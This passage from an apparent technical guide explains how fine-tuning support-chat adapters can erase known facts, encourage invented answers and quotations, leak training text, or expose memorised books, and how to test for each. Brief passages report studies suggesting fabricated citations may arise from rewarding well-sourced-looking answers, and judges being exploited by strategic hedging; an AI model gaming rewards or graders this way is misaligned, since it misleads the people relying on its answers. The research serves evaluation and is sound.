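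The formula simplifies how a transformer works. Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which facts training will damage most, not how many points a model will lose. For the furniture shop, it suggests that training on customers' towns and realistic product names would disturb more of the model's knowledge than training on order numbers, although an adapter could memorise all three. Nobody seems to have tested this on support data.

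### The habit of answering

The experiment with identifiers shows that a general habit of answering doesn't explain why models lose facts they knew. It provides much less evidence about how that habit affects questions the model could never answer, where it should do the most harm. The held-out set contained no such questions, and the researchers didn't measure how often the model declined to answer. The model might also have learnt to guess only about names that look like place names, and the identifiers don't.

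Other evidence suggests that the habit is real. In Pletenev and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, training on ten new facts removed every "I don't know" from the model's answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a 2024 study by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training examples did. If those examples gave confident answers, the model will too, so examples that admitted ignorance should teach it to do the same.

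Becker and colleagues' results fit this. They rewrote the training replies to remove claims the base model couldn't recall, and replaced a reply with a refusal if too little was left. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Training replies | Requests declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36% |
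| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56% |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The number of supported claims also fell by half. Most refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily trained model had invented things. But on a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also declined to describe some well-known ones.

The rewriting both removed unknown claims and added refusals, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Becker and colleagues report reproducing the effect by varying only the share of known claims in the data, which suggests that the refusals weren't the whole reason.

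Having the base model write its own training answers, a seemingly simpler way to keep out unknown facts, didn't work in the same study. The share of supported claims in biographies was 34%, slightly lower than with the original replies. The model's own answers contained errors, and training repeated them. Checking those answers against Wikipedia before training raised the share to 42%.

### What an adapter prevents

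Kaplan and colleagues compared ways of limiting the damage, all with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same mixture of 16,000 facts. The LoRA adapters covered both the attention and MLP layers.

| Training method | New facts learnt | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
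| Self-distillation, all weights | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

LoRA recovered only 3 to 5 of the 15 lost points. The higher rank did slightly better, so these results give no reason to expect a smaller adapter to be safer. However, the team tried only two ranks. Other methods that limit changes to the weights, such as penalising the model for moving far from a saved copy, also left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%.

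The adapters did badly here because they learnt the new facts as thoroughly as full fine-tuning did. In an example closer to a company's use, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, trained a rank-64 adapter for Llama-2-7B on questions and answers about a software library. Although the test questions closely resembled the training ones, 18% of the answers were wrong and another 38% were right but included unrequested details. Answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, and someone has to check every extra detail in a support reply. The model is old, and the study doesn't report how it answered before training.

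Training only the attention layers matched the design rule almost exactly. The model learnt the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, and took in almost none of the new facts. But an attention-only adapter might not do the same, because Kaplan and colleagues trained the full attention matrices, and Tan and colleagues found that attention adapters can store arbitrary text, though less than MLP adapters can.

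The results for larger models are also unclear. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, and that only training a single matrix within the block prevented it. But in the scores they cite, the whole block does as well as any single matrix. A developer considering attention-only training should therefore measure its effect on their own model.

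*Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, by Narula, Sharma and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that rank dominates forgetting. They trained adapters for Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and measured the damage on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Adding 100 ordinary examples to the training data reduced one run's forgetting score from 0.352 to 0.142, while adding 100 "endogenous" examples, presumably from the model itself, reduced it to 0.070. Accuracy on the medical questions stayed at about 78%. Exam scores are a less direct measure than counting invented facts, and the team has yet to run several planned checks. But the results suggest that a few well-chosen extra examples can prevent much of the damage without changing the rank.

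### Keeping the model close to its earlier predictions

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts with much less damage. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learnt the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mixture and minimised

L_task + λ · L_distill

where L_task is the ordinary training loss. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 for ordinary training.

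The penalty works because it acts on the model's predictions. If asked where Bergadena is, the frozen copy might give Italy 40%, Spain 20% and Greece 5%. Training has to raise the probability of Greece, but the penalty discourages changing the distribution more than the new fact requires. Applying the penalty to only the 76 tokens with the highest probabilities in the frozen copy worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. A penalty on changes to the weights also failed, which makes sense if the damage depends on which subjects overlap rather than on how far the weights move.

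The copy has to be saved at the right time, because one saved before any training slowed learning and gave the worst held-out accuracy of those tested. A developer training an adapter could save it after its first pass and use that version as the reference, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

They did test both remedies on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers that resembles behavioural training data more closely than lists of facts do. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples for five passes. A judge model compared the trained model's answers with reference answers after the fourth pass, and they measured accuracy on held-out known facts after the fifth.

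| Training | Answers preferred to the reference | Held-out facts correct | Points below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | n/a |
| Standard, all weights | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

Both remedies preserved more facts, though attention-only training lowered answer quality by a few points. These effects are less certain than in the controlled experiment because the factual test had only 229 questions. The 7.4-point loss amounts to 17 questions, and the model given standard training answered only 6 fewer questions correctly than the untrained model.

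Standard training reached the peak of 86.9% after its third pass, and stopping there would have avoided the loss. In the controlled experiment, too, the model learnt the task in the first pass or two and the unknown facts later. A developer who wants only the behaviour may therefore benefit from stopping early, but needs a factual test during training to know when to stop.

### Ending on familiar facts

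The order of the examples also matters. Dang and colleagues created 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They first taught a model the details of 2,000 of them, using half for training questions and half for testing, and kept the other 1,000 as a source of new facts. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on questions about these details.

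When the training questions about birth years all concerned new people, accuracy on known birth years fell from 55% to 25%. Results were similar for the other three kinds of fact. Even a small number of new facts did severe damage if the training set had no known facts of the same kind. A shop's data may well have no known facts about delivery partners, since the base model won't know any of the shop's partners.

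Training also reduced performance on questions with similar wording. In tests with reasoning questions, performance dropped by 17% to 19% when a question shared most of its words with the training task, even if it asked for something different. The drop was less than 7% when a question asked for the same thing in different words.

As a remedy, Dang and colleagues saved some known facts for the end of training. In a hard test, they first trained the model only on new facts, then on known facts that made up the last 20% of the data. It was almost as accurate as a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together gave worse results. Ending with known facts still helped when they made up only 5% of the data, and when they excluded the kind of fact being tested, so the model wasn't simply relearning particular answers.

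Dang and colleagues think training on new facts teaches the model to pay less attention to the name in a question and more to the words around it. Training on familiar facts restores that attention. Ghosal and colleagues had earlier found something similar, as summarised in *PRISM* (2026): training on poorly stored facts led models to give generic but plausible answers even when they held the right one. Measured attention to the name fell along with accuracy, and holding it constant reduced the damage. But Kaplan and colleagues found just as much forgetting when they froze the attention layers and trained only the MLP layers. So forgetting can't require changes to the attention weights, although attention may still shift because its inputs change.

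Most of these experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none used LoRA. Still, the remedy takes almost no effort to try, and a team that has tested its model for abstention training already has a list of facts the model knows.

### Training text labelled as false

Evidence suggests that labelling wrong or outdated replies in the training data does little to stop a model from learning them during supervised training. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B on documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Text before and after each document stated that its contents were untrue. After training, the models treated the claims as fictional in only about 9% of their answers.

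Removing the labels made no consistent difference. The models rejected the Sheeran claim 22% of the time with or without them. They rejected claims about an invented dentist 30% of the time when the documents had no labels and never when they did. The same kind of model interprets such a label correctly when the document is in its prompt. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, who named this effect "negation neglect" earlier in 2026, found that it also affects behaviour. According to Penman, the team's model adopted bad behaviour from examples marked as forbidden almost as often as from unmarked ones.

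Penman suggests that the label may be too short compared with the document. The loss counts every token, and most of the tokens state the claim. Training on an old support reply that promises 60 days, followed by a note that the agent was wrong, therefore mainly teaches the model to say "60 days".

Penman tested two ways to make the label work. In the first, a copy of the model reads the document with its label, and the adapter is trained to match that copy's answers to questions about the document. Models trained this way rejected the Sheeran claim 95% of the time and the dentist claims every time. The second, Penman's own method, uses a set of small networks to adjust each training step so that the adapter learns the content as fiction. It scored between 76% and 94% on four sets of documents, but preparing it took about 190 GPU-hours for one base model and one adapter configuration. It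 is also the work of a single author, and the base model graded the answers for two of the four sets.

Most developers will find it easier to keep false statements out of the text the model learns to produce. A superseded policy can appear in the prompt, marked as superseded, if the answer uses the current one. Some training software trains on the prompt as well as the answer by default, so this setting is worth checking. In preference training, a wrong reply can also be used as the worse answer in a pair.

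### Choosing facts for the examples

These results suggest that every fact in a behavioural example's answer should either appear in the prompt or be something the base model already learned in pretraining. Text that makes no factual claim, such as an apology or a question to the customer, can stay as it is.

Suppose one of the furniture shop's old replies reads: "I'm so sorry about your desk. You have 30 days to return it, and our Ghent depot collects on Thursdays. EU law also gives you 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase." The apology can stay because the customer's message mentions the desk. The 30 days can stay if the returns policy is in the prompt. The depot and its collection day appear in neither the message nor the policy, so the shop should delete that clause or add the delivery document to the prompt. The 14 days can stay if the base model reliably gives that figure without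 documents.

Becker and colleagues' method would automate most of this. It needs ten short answers from the base model for each claim that the prompt doesn't supply, so 2,000 chats with two such claims each would take 40,000 answers. The shop would have to repeat the test if it changed its base model, for the same reason it can't reuse abstention labels.

If removing the unsupported claims leaves nothing useful, the shop should replace the reply with an admission of ignorance or a handover, which the training set needs anyway. A few unknown facts will get through the check, so the shop should also stop training once the model has learnt the behaviour, and keep the examples with the most carefully tested facts for the end.

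## How behavioural training produces memorised quotation

An assistant with an adapter can produce three kinds of unwanted quotation. Two are the forms of memorised quotation defined earlier, in which the assistant repeats words from the adapter's training examples or from the base model's pretraining text. In the third, the assistant puts an invented sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to the returns policy. All three can look the same to a customer, but the shop can often tell them apart by searching for the words. Words from the shop's own chats are in its training file, words from pretraining text are probably on the web, and an invented sentence is in neither place.

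LoRA usually leaks less of its training text than full fine-tuning, but it still leaks some. An adapter can also cause the model to reproduce long passages that the base model had already memorised, although the evidence comes from fiction rather than support chats. Less is known about how training affects invented quotations.

### Text from the adapter's own examples

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying by adapters. They trained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers from 2023, long after GPT-2 was first trained. They used either full fine-tuning or rank-16 adapters on the attention layers, then had each model write 1,000 passages without a prompt. A plagiarism detector checked these passages for wording, paraphrases and ideas taken from the training papers.

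When each training text appeared 20 times, the detector found paraphrased text in more than half of the passages from the smallest fully trained model. With adapters, the rate stayed close to zero for every model size and number of repetitions. Wang and Li found a similar result with a looser measure, which scored how close each passage was in meaning to the nearest training text. Most passages from the adapted models scored around 0.4 to 0.5, below the 0.8 threshold for strong similarity.

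This was a weak attempt at extraction, because a model that has memorised a paper may never happen to start writing it. But in a support chat, a customer's question that closely resembles one in the training data gives the model a strong cue for the old reply. Wang and Li also report a single learning rate for all their methods, which may have held the adapters back, as in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison.

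Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested whether a model would reproduce medical records from its training data. They added 1,304 records to three sets of medical questions and answers, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they gave the model between 10 and 500 tokens from a record and had it write the next 50. They counted an exact match if all 50 tokens were correct, and a near-copy if the output scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

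Their main experiments used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of data. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy on medical questions. It also reduced memorisation when all the data was in one place. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the model reproduced more training text when records were repeated and when the prompt included more of the record. The researchers kept the 50 target tokens the same for every prompt length, so easier target text can't explain the increase with longer prompts.

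The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, trained with LoRA on all the data in one place.

| Rank | Exact matches, records appearing once | Exact matches, records repeated ten times | Near-copies, records repeated ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 2.0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.1% | 51.0% |
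| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 62.3% | 53.0% |

Exact copying was rare in both studies at rank 16, which Wang and Li used for most of their tests. At rank 64, the model reproduced a fifth of the repeated records.

Rank matters more for exact copying than it did for capacity. Even the rank-4 adapter has about 6 million parameters, which should be enough room for a few hundred records. But as Xu and colleagues' experiments showed, an adapter can store most of a text without being able to recite it. If the model's first choice is right for 95% of tokens and its errors are independent, it will get 50 tokens in a row right only 8% of the time. At 99%, it will do so 61% of the time. A modest improvement in storage can therefore cause a large jump in exact copying.

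### Why a stock phrase is likely to return

The tenfold reduction is the best case. On legal summaries, LoRA cut the rate of near-copies from 29% to 6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 55% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter model. On financial questions, the larger model's rate fell only from 55% to 50%. Bossy and colleagues suspect that their default training settings didn't suit the larger model well on the financial data. Even so, a developer can't assume LoRA will prevent copying.

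Low rates of copying can also matter when the data is private. At rank 16, the model produced near-copies of 1.7% of the medical records that appeared only once in the training data. At that rate, 34 of the furniture shop's 2,000 chats would be at risk from someone who knew how they began.

The adapter is most likely to reproduce a stock phrase that appears in many of the training examples. Suppose 500 of the shop's 2,000 chats contain the sentence "Sofie from our returns team will call you within two working days." Over three passes through the data, the adapter trains on this sentence 1,500 times, whereas each repeated medical record in the federated experiments came up about 50 times. The stock sentence also follows many different questions, so the model can learn to produce it after almost any complaint, without a long cue.

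Neither study tested stock phrases in support chats, but the engineer's Qwen3 4B adapter described earlier had a similar fault. It repeated instructions that had leaked into its training answers. Repeated wording is often harmless and is part of a house tone. It becomes a problem when it includes a name, a deadline or a promise, because the assistant may repeat it to customers Sofie will never call. The shop should remove such details from repeated sentences or move them to the prompt, and vary the remaining wording.

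Stopping training early also helps. In one of Bossy and colleagues' runs, memorisation kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, reduced memorisation and slightly improved accuracy. They also reduced copying by combining LoRA with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that the model isn't trained on the whole passage, but none of these methods eliminated memorisation.

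### Books that the adapter never saw

Removing private details from the training examples doesn't remove text that the base model already holds. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning on one author's books can make a model reproduce books by other authors. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books excluded from the fine-tuning data. Before testing the models on 51 of these books, by 32 different authors, they fine-tuned them only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51.

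The study measured coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced, across all its answers, in runs of at least five words. It sampled 100 answers for each passage of the book, marked every matching run, and removed phrases that were already in the prompt. If the remaining runs include 40,000 words of a 100,000-word book, coverage is 40%, even if no single answer contains more than a few sentences of the book.

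Some matches happen by chance, because unrelated books share phrases such as "at the end of the". Liu and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing books with unrelated texts.

| What they compared with the book | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| An unrelated book | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned models' answers about an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| Answers from GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.4% |
| Answers from models fine-tuned on the same author's other books | 35.2% |
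| Answers from models fine-tuned on a different author | 48.5% |

The last average is 6.6 times that of the untuned GPT-4o. This ratio is rough because the fine-tuned averages combine three models and all the figures include chance matches, though these account for only about 11 of the 48.5 points.

Training on a different author gave the higher average probably because the two sets of test books differ. The books by other authors include bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and the models generally reproduced more of popular books.

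Most matches were short. For books by other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Long runs covered much more of some books, however. Tuned GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. The longest runs in the study exceeded 460 words, whereas untuned GPT-4o never produced more than 26 words in a row.

These passages must come from pretraining rather than the adapter, because the fine-tuning data did not include the test books and the prompts did not contain the passages. The three models also tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which would be unlikely if they were composing new text.

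A further test on Llama-3.1-405B, whose developer published versions from before and after instruction training, supports the same conclusion. Coverage was 92% in the pretrained version, fell to between 10% and 25% after instruction training, and rose to between 50% and 80% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Instruction training apparently made the books harder to extract without erasing them. The RL study mentioned earlier, in which harmless questions made memorised private data easier to extract, also suggests that further training can expose memorised text that the new training data doesn't contain.

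### What the books imply for a support adapter

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Joan Didion's books, excluding *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, and the model then reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of the excluded book. A low-rank update is therefore enough to bring out a long passage. They trained GPT-4o and Gemini through the providers' own services and don't say whether those services use adapters.

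The type of training text seems to matter a lot. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels made the model reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories barely raised coverage and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues argue that training on Woolf reconnects the model to text it has stored, because her novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the synthetic stories were not.

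That is encouraging for the furniture shop, since its private chats probably weren't in the pretraining data either. But the control tested only one book, and the synthetic stories may have differed from the novels in style. A simple style could have moved the model away from a novelist's wording, whatever its pretraining data contained. Liu and colleagues also didn't report a control with support chats, tone examples or escalation examples, so their results don't show whether an adapter trained on these would make a model recite books.

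The risk is probably highest for a tone adapter trained on published writing, such as a brand voice copied from a magazine columnist. That writing resembles the novels in style and, like them, was probably in the pretraining data. The model might then reproduce passages that nobody asked for. Of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described, compared with 14% for the adapted DeepSeek model. An escalation adapter trained on short, original handover messages has much less in common with these experiments.

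### Quotations that match no source

An invented quotation needs a different test, because there is no original passage to find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for errors in legal writing, treats a quotation as false if any visible text inside the quotation marks is missing from the court's opinion. An ellipsis may stand only for omitted words.

A simple text search can be too strict. *GRACE* (2026), which introduces a dataset on Canadian law, reports that an Nvidia model often joined the opening of a legal provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. Both parts were genuine, but the joined sentence appeared nowhere in the act. The researchers therefore used several levels of matching, from identical text to separate fragments that all occur in the source, and rejected questions with quotations that matched only in part or not at all. The furniture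 shop would need to be stricter with its own policy, because omitting "unless the customer caused the damage" could change a sentence's meaning.

Current models can usually copy a quotation accurately when they have the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. For 11 models, at least 94% of the quotations matched the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and ellipses. The rates were lower for GPT-4.1-mini (66%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69%) and GLM-4.7-Flash (79%). A quotation that failed the check may have been a rewording of a real sentence rather than an invention. The match rates would probably be lower without the guidelines in the prompt.

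An accurate quotation can still mislead a reader if it supports only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5's quotations all matched their sources, and 98% of its claims had one attached, but the quotation supported the whole claim in only 37% of cases. One answer recommended a daily dose of aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quotation covered the dose but not the week. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the text the model had read. When another model searched those sections for it, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%.

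Zhang and colleagues varied the model and, in a further test, the instructions, but they didn't vary the fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an adapter would make quotation more or less accurate.

### Whether training encourages invention

The closest evidence on training is about invented references, not invented quotations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared three families of open models at four stages: pretrained, after SFT, after preference training, and final release. The models answered 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. On questions about real but little-cited work, the estimated probability that an answer included a fabricated or misused reference rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the increase came with SFT.

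The pretrained models invented fewer references partly because they seldom gave any. Between the pretrained and final models, the average number of references per answer rose about sevenfold across all questions, and the probability of a bad reference on little-cited topics rose about twelvefold. The larger number of references therefore probably explains much of the rise in bad references, but not all of it.

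In the models with any training beyond pretraining, asking for at least two citations raised the probability of a bad citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. Telling the models that they could admit uncertainty reduced the share of answers with any reference from 68% to 32%.

Naboulsi concludes that rewards for answers that look well sourced may be responsible, but that the experiment doesn't prove it. The models may simply have become better at following an instruction to cite. The grading is also uncertain, because it relied on a model searching the web, and only one person labelled the answers used to check it. The study compared published models rather than adapters, so it doesn't show how much a small behavioural adapter would change.

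Still, a shop could easily teach the same habit with example replies that often say "As our policy states" and then quote a policy that isn't in the prompt. From these, the adapter learns to produce quotation marks and official-sounding text without a source to copy. Quotations in the examples, like facts, should therefore also appear in the prompt, and they should match word for word. It is safer to have the model choose sentence numbers, as the citation adapter described earlier does, and have ordinary software copy those sentences into the reply. The model could still choose the wrong sentence, but it couldn't change the policy's wording.

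## How to test a behavioural adapter

The furniture shop needs to know whether its assistant learnt the intended behaviour, whether it also learnt facts or wording from the example chats, and whether it lost any of the base model's abilities. The shop should put the same questions to the base model and compare the results. The base model may already be polite, know a fact or invent policies, so scores for the adapted model alone can't show what the training changed.

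### Five conditions

Switching the adapter and retrieval on and off independently gives four conditions. In a fifth, the shop asks for the behaviour in the base model's prompt.

| Model | Documents | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | What the model already knew, and how often it already guessed |
| Adapted model | No | What training added to the model's knowledge or removed from it |
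| Base model | Yes | How well the model uses documents without training |
| Adapted model | Yes | How the assistant will behave in use |
| Base model, with the behaviour described in its prompt | Yes | How much an instruction achieves without training |

The fifth condition can show that the adapter is unnecessary. In the experiment by Gerard and colleagues, an instruction reproduced a community's outlook almost as well as fine-tuning did. The comparison is fair only if the shop writes the prompt carefully and includes a few examples of good replies.

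Everything else should stay the same across conditions, including the retrieved passages, the sampling settings and the limit on answer length. A short limit can reverse a result, as it did in Sadasivan's programming test. The shop should count the answers that hit the limit in each condition, and raise the limit until almost none do.

### Behaviour on new topics

The shop trained its adapter on chats about deliveries and returns, so it should test the behaviour on subjects those chats never mention, such as gift cards, invoices and job applications. It can compare how often replies show the behaviour on new and familiar topics. If the assistant is calm and brief about cracked desks but not about invoices, the adapter has tied the behaviour to the subject. The shop should also test messages that call for a different response, such as a customer's thank-you note. If the assistant apologises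 in reply, it has learnt the habit too broadly.

For decisions such as handing over a case, consistency matters too. Gerard and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of responses of type k. Entropy is zero if the model responds the same way every time. Their community-trained models stayed below 0.7 bits, while the controls exceeded 1.2. If the shop's assistant hands over the same case in three tries out of five, its entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a choice between two actions. Customers with the same problem would then get different treatment more or less by luck.

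Ordinary software can score many behaviours. For example, a log shows whether the assistant called the refund tool. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses fixed rules to count hedging phrases in answers about disputed and settled questions, and scores an answer 1 if it contains no hedge and 0 otherwise. A count like this applies the same rules to both models, but it doesn't measure whether a hedge is appropriate. The shop needs the comparison between right and wrong answers described earlier to check that.

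### Judges that react to hedging

Testing tone usually requires a judge, often another language model. Sadasivan's judge gave the adapted model credit for hedging phrases wherever they appeared. Other judges penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to 2,000 answers that people had already graded, leaving the facts unchanged. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in neutral wording, but only 48% with the phrases added. It also rejected more of the wrong answers, 87% instead of 47%, so it was apparently responding to the hedge rather than to whether the answer was correct. Llama-3-70B's acceptance of correct answers fell only from 95% to 92%, and human judges showed no such bias.

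These judges are old, and a current one may do better, but the shop can run the same check in an afternoon. The shop adds or removes a hedge in answers with known grades, then counts how many verdicts on factual correctness change. The same paper calls this the verdict switch rate, and it should be near zero.

A judge that scores hedging needs the reverse check, because its verdict should change when a needed hedge is removed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge may miss a deleted hedge but notice a broadened claim, such as when "some sofas" becomes "all sofas". The judge's instructions can also penalise vagueness. *PReMISE* (2026), which audits the scoring rules given to judges, lists "pervasive strategic hedging" among the signs that an answer is exploiting those rules. The instructions must be the same for both models, and the judge shouldn't know which model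 wrote an answer.

### Facts from the training examples

To test for leakage, the shop turns off retrieval and asks the adapted model about facts in the training replies, such as the Ghent depot's collection day. Most of these facts are absent from the base model's training data, so any gain in accuracy over the base model suggests that the adapter stored them.

Some of the gain may come from guessing, though. If the base model declines to name a collection day and the adapted model always names one, the adapted model will sometimes be right by luck. The shop therefore also needs questions about similar facts that it kept out of training. Leakage is then

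(gain on facts in the training replies) − (gain on similar facts kept out)

In an invented example, the base model and the adapted model each answer 100 questions on the trained facts and 100 on other facts. The base model gets 6 right in each set. The adapted model gets 29 right on the trained facts and 10 on the others. The gains are 23 and 4 points, so leakage is about 19 points.

The addition experiments by Tan and colleagues show why such a control matters. Adapters trained with GRPO saved 113 more bits on their training sums than on unseen ones, but control adapters that had seen neither set also saved 55 more bits on the training sums. About half the apparent memorisation therefore came from a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

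How serious a leak is depends on the fact. Leaking a depot's collection day is harmless until the day changes, but leaking a single customer's order number is a privacy breach even if no other answer leaks anything.

### Planted markers

Since the shop can't write a question for every detail in 2,000 chats, it can plant random strings and measure how readily its training method stores them. It might add invented eight-digit reference numbers to some replies, each appearing once, four times or 16 times, and leave other random numbers out for comparison. After training, it asks the model for each reference number and records the probability the model gives to the right one.

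The probability a model assigns to the correct answer is more informative than the answer it gives. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the adapter stored an average of 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit identifier that appeared four times in the supervised training data. With 7.5 bits missing, the model had roughly a 1 in 180 chance of producing the full number in one try. A tester who asked once would probably see nothing wrong, but an attacker could ask hundreds of times.

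These markers should go in a separate test copy of the adapter, so that customers never receive them. The shop should repeat the markers no more often than its real details recur. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that heavily repeated codes can make rarer ones easier to detect, so extreme repetition might exaggerate the problem.

### Copied passages and false quotations

Another test is to give the model the beginning of a training chat and compare its continuation with the original. The shop could supply the customer's message and the first ten words of the reply, sample several continuations, and record the longest run of words that matches the rest of the original reply. It should also try the customer's message alone, since a real customer would provide only that.

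Some overlap is normal because staff reuse phrases. The shop can estimate how much to expect by comparing the adapter's output with replies it kept out of training. If the longest match with those replies is usually seven words, a 40-word match with a training reply is almost certainly memorised.

The same procedure works for well-known text, such as consumer laws, large retailers' terms of sale and the openings of novels. The base model may already reproduce long passages of this text, so the test compares the length of matches with the adapter off and on. If matches are much longer with it on, training has made text from pretraining easier to extract, as it did in the experiments with novels.

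To test quotations from policies, the shop turns retrieval on and uses software to search the cited document for each quoted sentence. Half of the test questions should come with a page that lacks the answer, because an assistant with nothing to quote is more likely to invent something. The shop should count all quotations as well as the false ones. An adapter that makes the assistant quote twice as often will produce more false quotations even if each one is as reliable as before.

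A clean result has limits. Suppose the shop runs 300 prompts and finds no copied passage. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 10,000 chats a month, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 copied passages. In general, a clean test of n prompts leaves room for a rate of about 3/n, so getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts. Even then, the limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

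### Questions the base model could answer

To find lost knowledge, the shop asks the adapted model, without documents, questions that the base model answered correctly. These should cover consumer law, general facts about furniture, and subjects unrelated to the shop. Many can come from the list of known facts used in abstention training, as long as the shop keeps some of those facts out of training.

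Testing only questions the base model once answered correctly can make the adapter look harmful when it isn't. If the base model answers one of these questions correctly 70% of the time, the adapted model will get it wrong about 30% of the time even if training changed nothing. The shop should therefore ask the base model again too, and compare the two new sets of answers. If the adapted model does worse, the shop should check whether the errors are concentrated among facts the base model knew weakly, which were the first to suffer in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

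### Things that don't exist

Questions about things that don't exist test whether the assistant still admits ignorance. If no company makes a particular sofa, any specific answer about its warranty is invented. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 non-existent terms built from real concepts. In some cases the average rate of invented answers reached 86.7%. Even leading models often failed to decline, especially when the question assumed that the thing existed.

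The shop should therefore ask both "Do you sell a Halden corner sofa?" and "How long is the warranty on the Halden corner sofa?" The second question doesn't invite a no, because it assumes that the shop sells the sofa. *HalluLens* (2025) makes up names either by mixing parts of real ones, which produces animals such as "Penapis lusitanica", or by asking a language model to invent businesses, events or products. Its false acceptance rate is the share of these names that the tested model treats as real.

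An invented name may already belong to something real, so *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) searched the web for each of its made-up names. It also dropped five of 156 candidates, four of them made up, because the untuned Llama-3.3-70B misjudged whether they were real. The web search is worth copying. The second filter suited that study but would distort this test, because removing every name the base model gets wrong guarantees it a perfect score and makes the adapter look worse than it is.

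If the adapted model invents more answers than the base model, training has probably weakened its tendency to decline, most likely because the example replies contain too few admissions of ignorance. If it declines more often on questions about real products as well, the examples contain too many admissions or have them in the wrong places.

### Documents with one fact swapped

The shop also needs to know whether the assistant follows the adapter or the document when they disagree. A tester can change one fact in a document, ask about it, and check whether the answer matches the new fact or the old one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues (2021) with formalising this kind of test.

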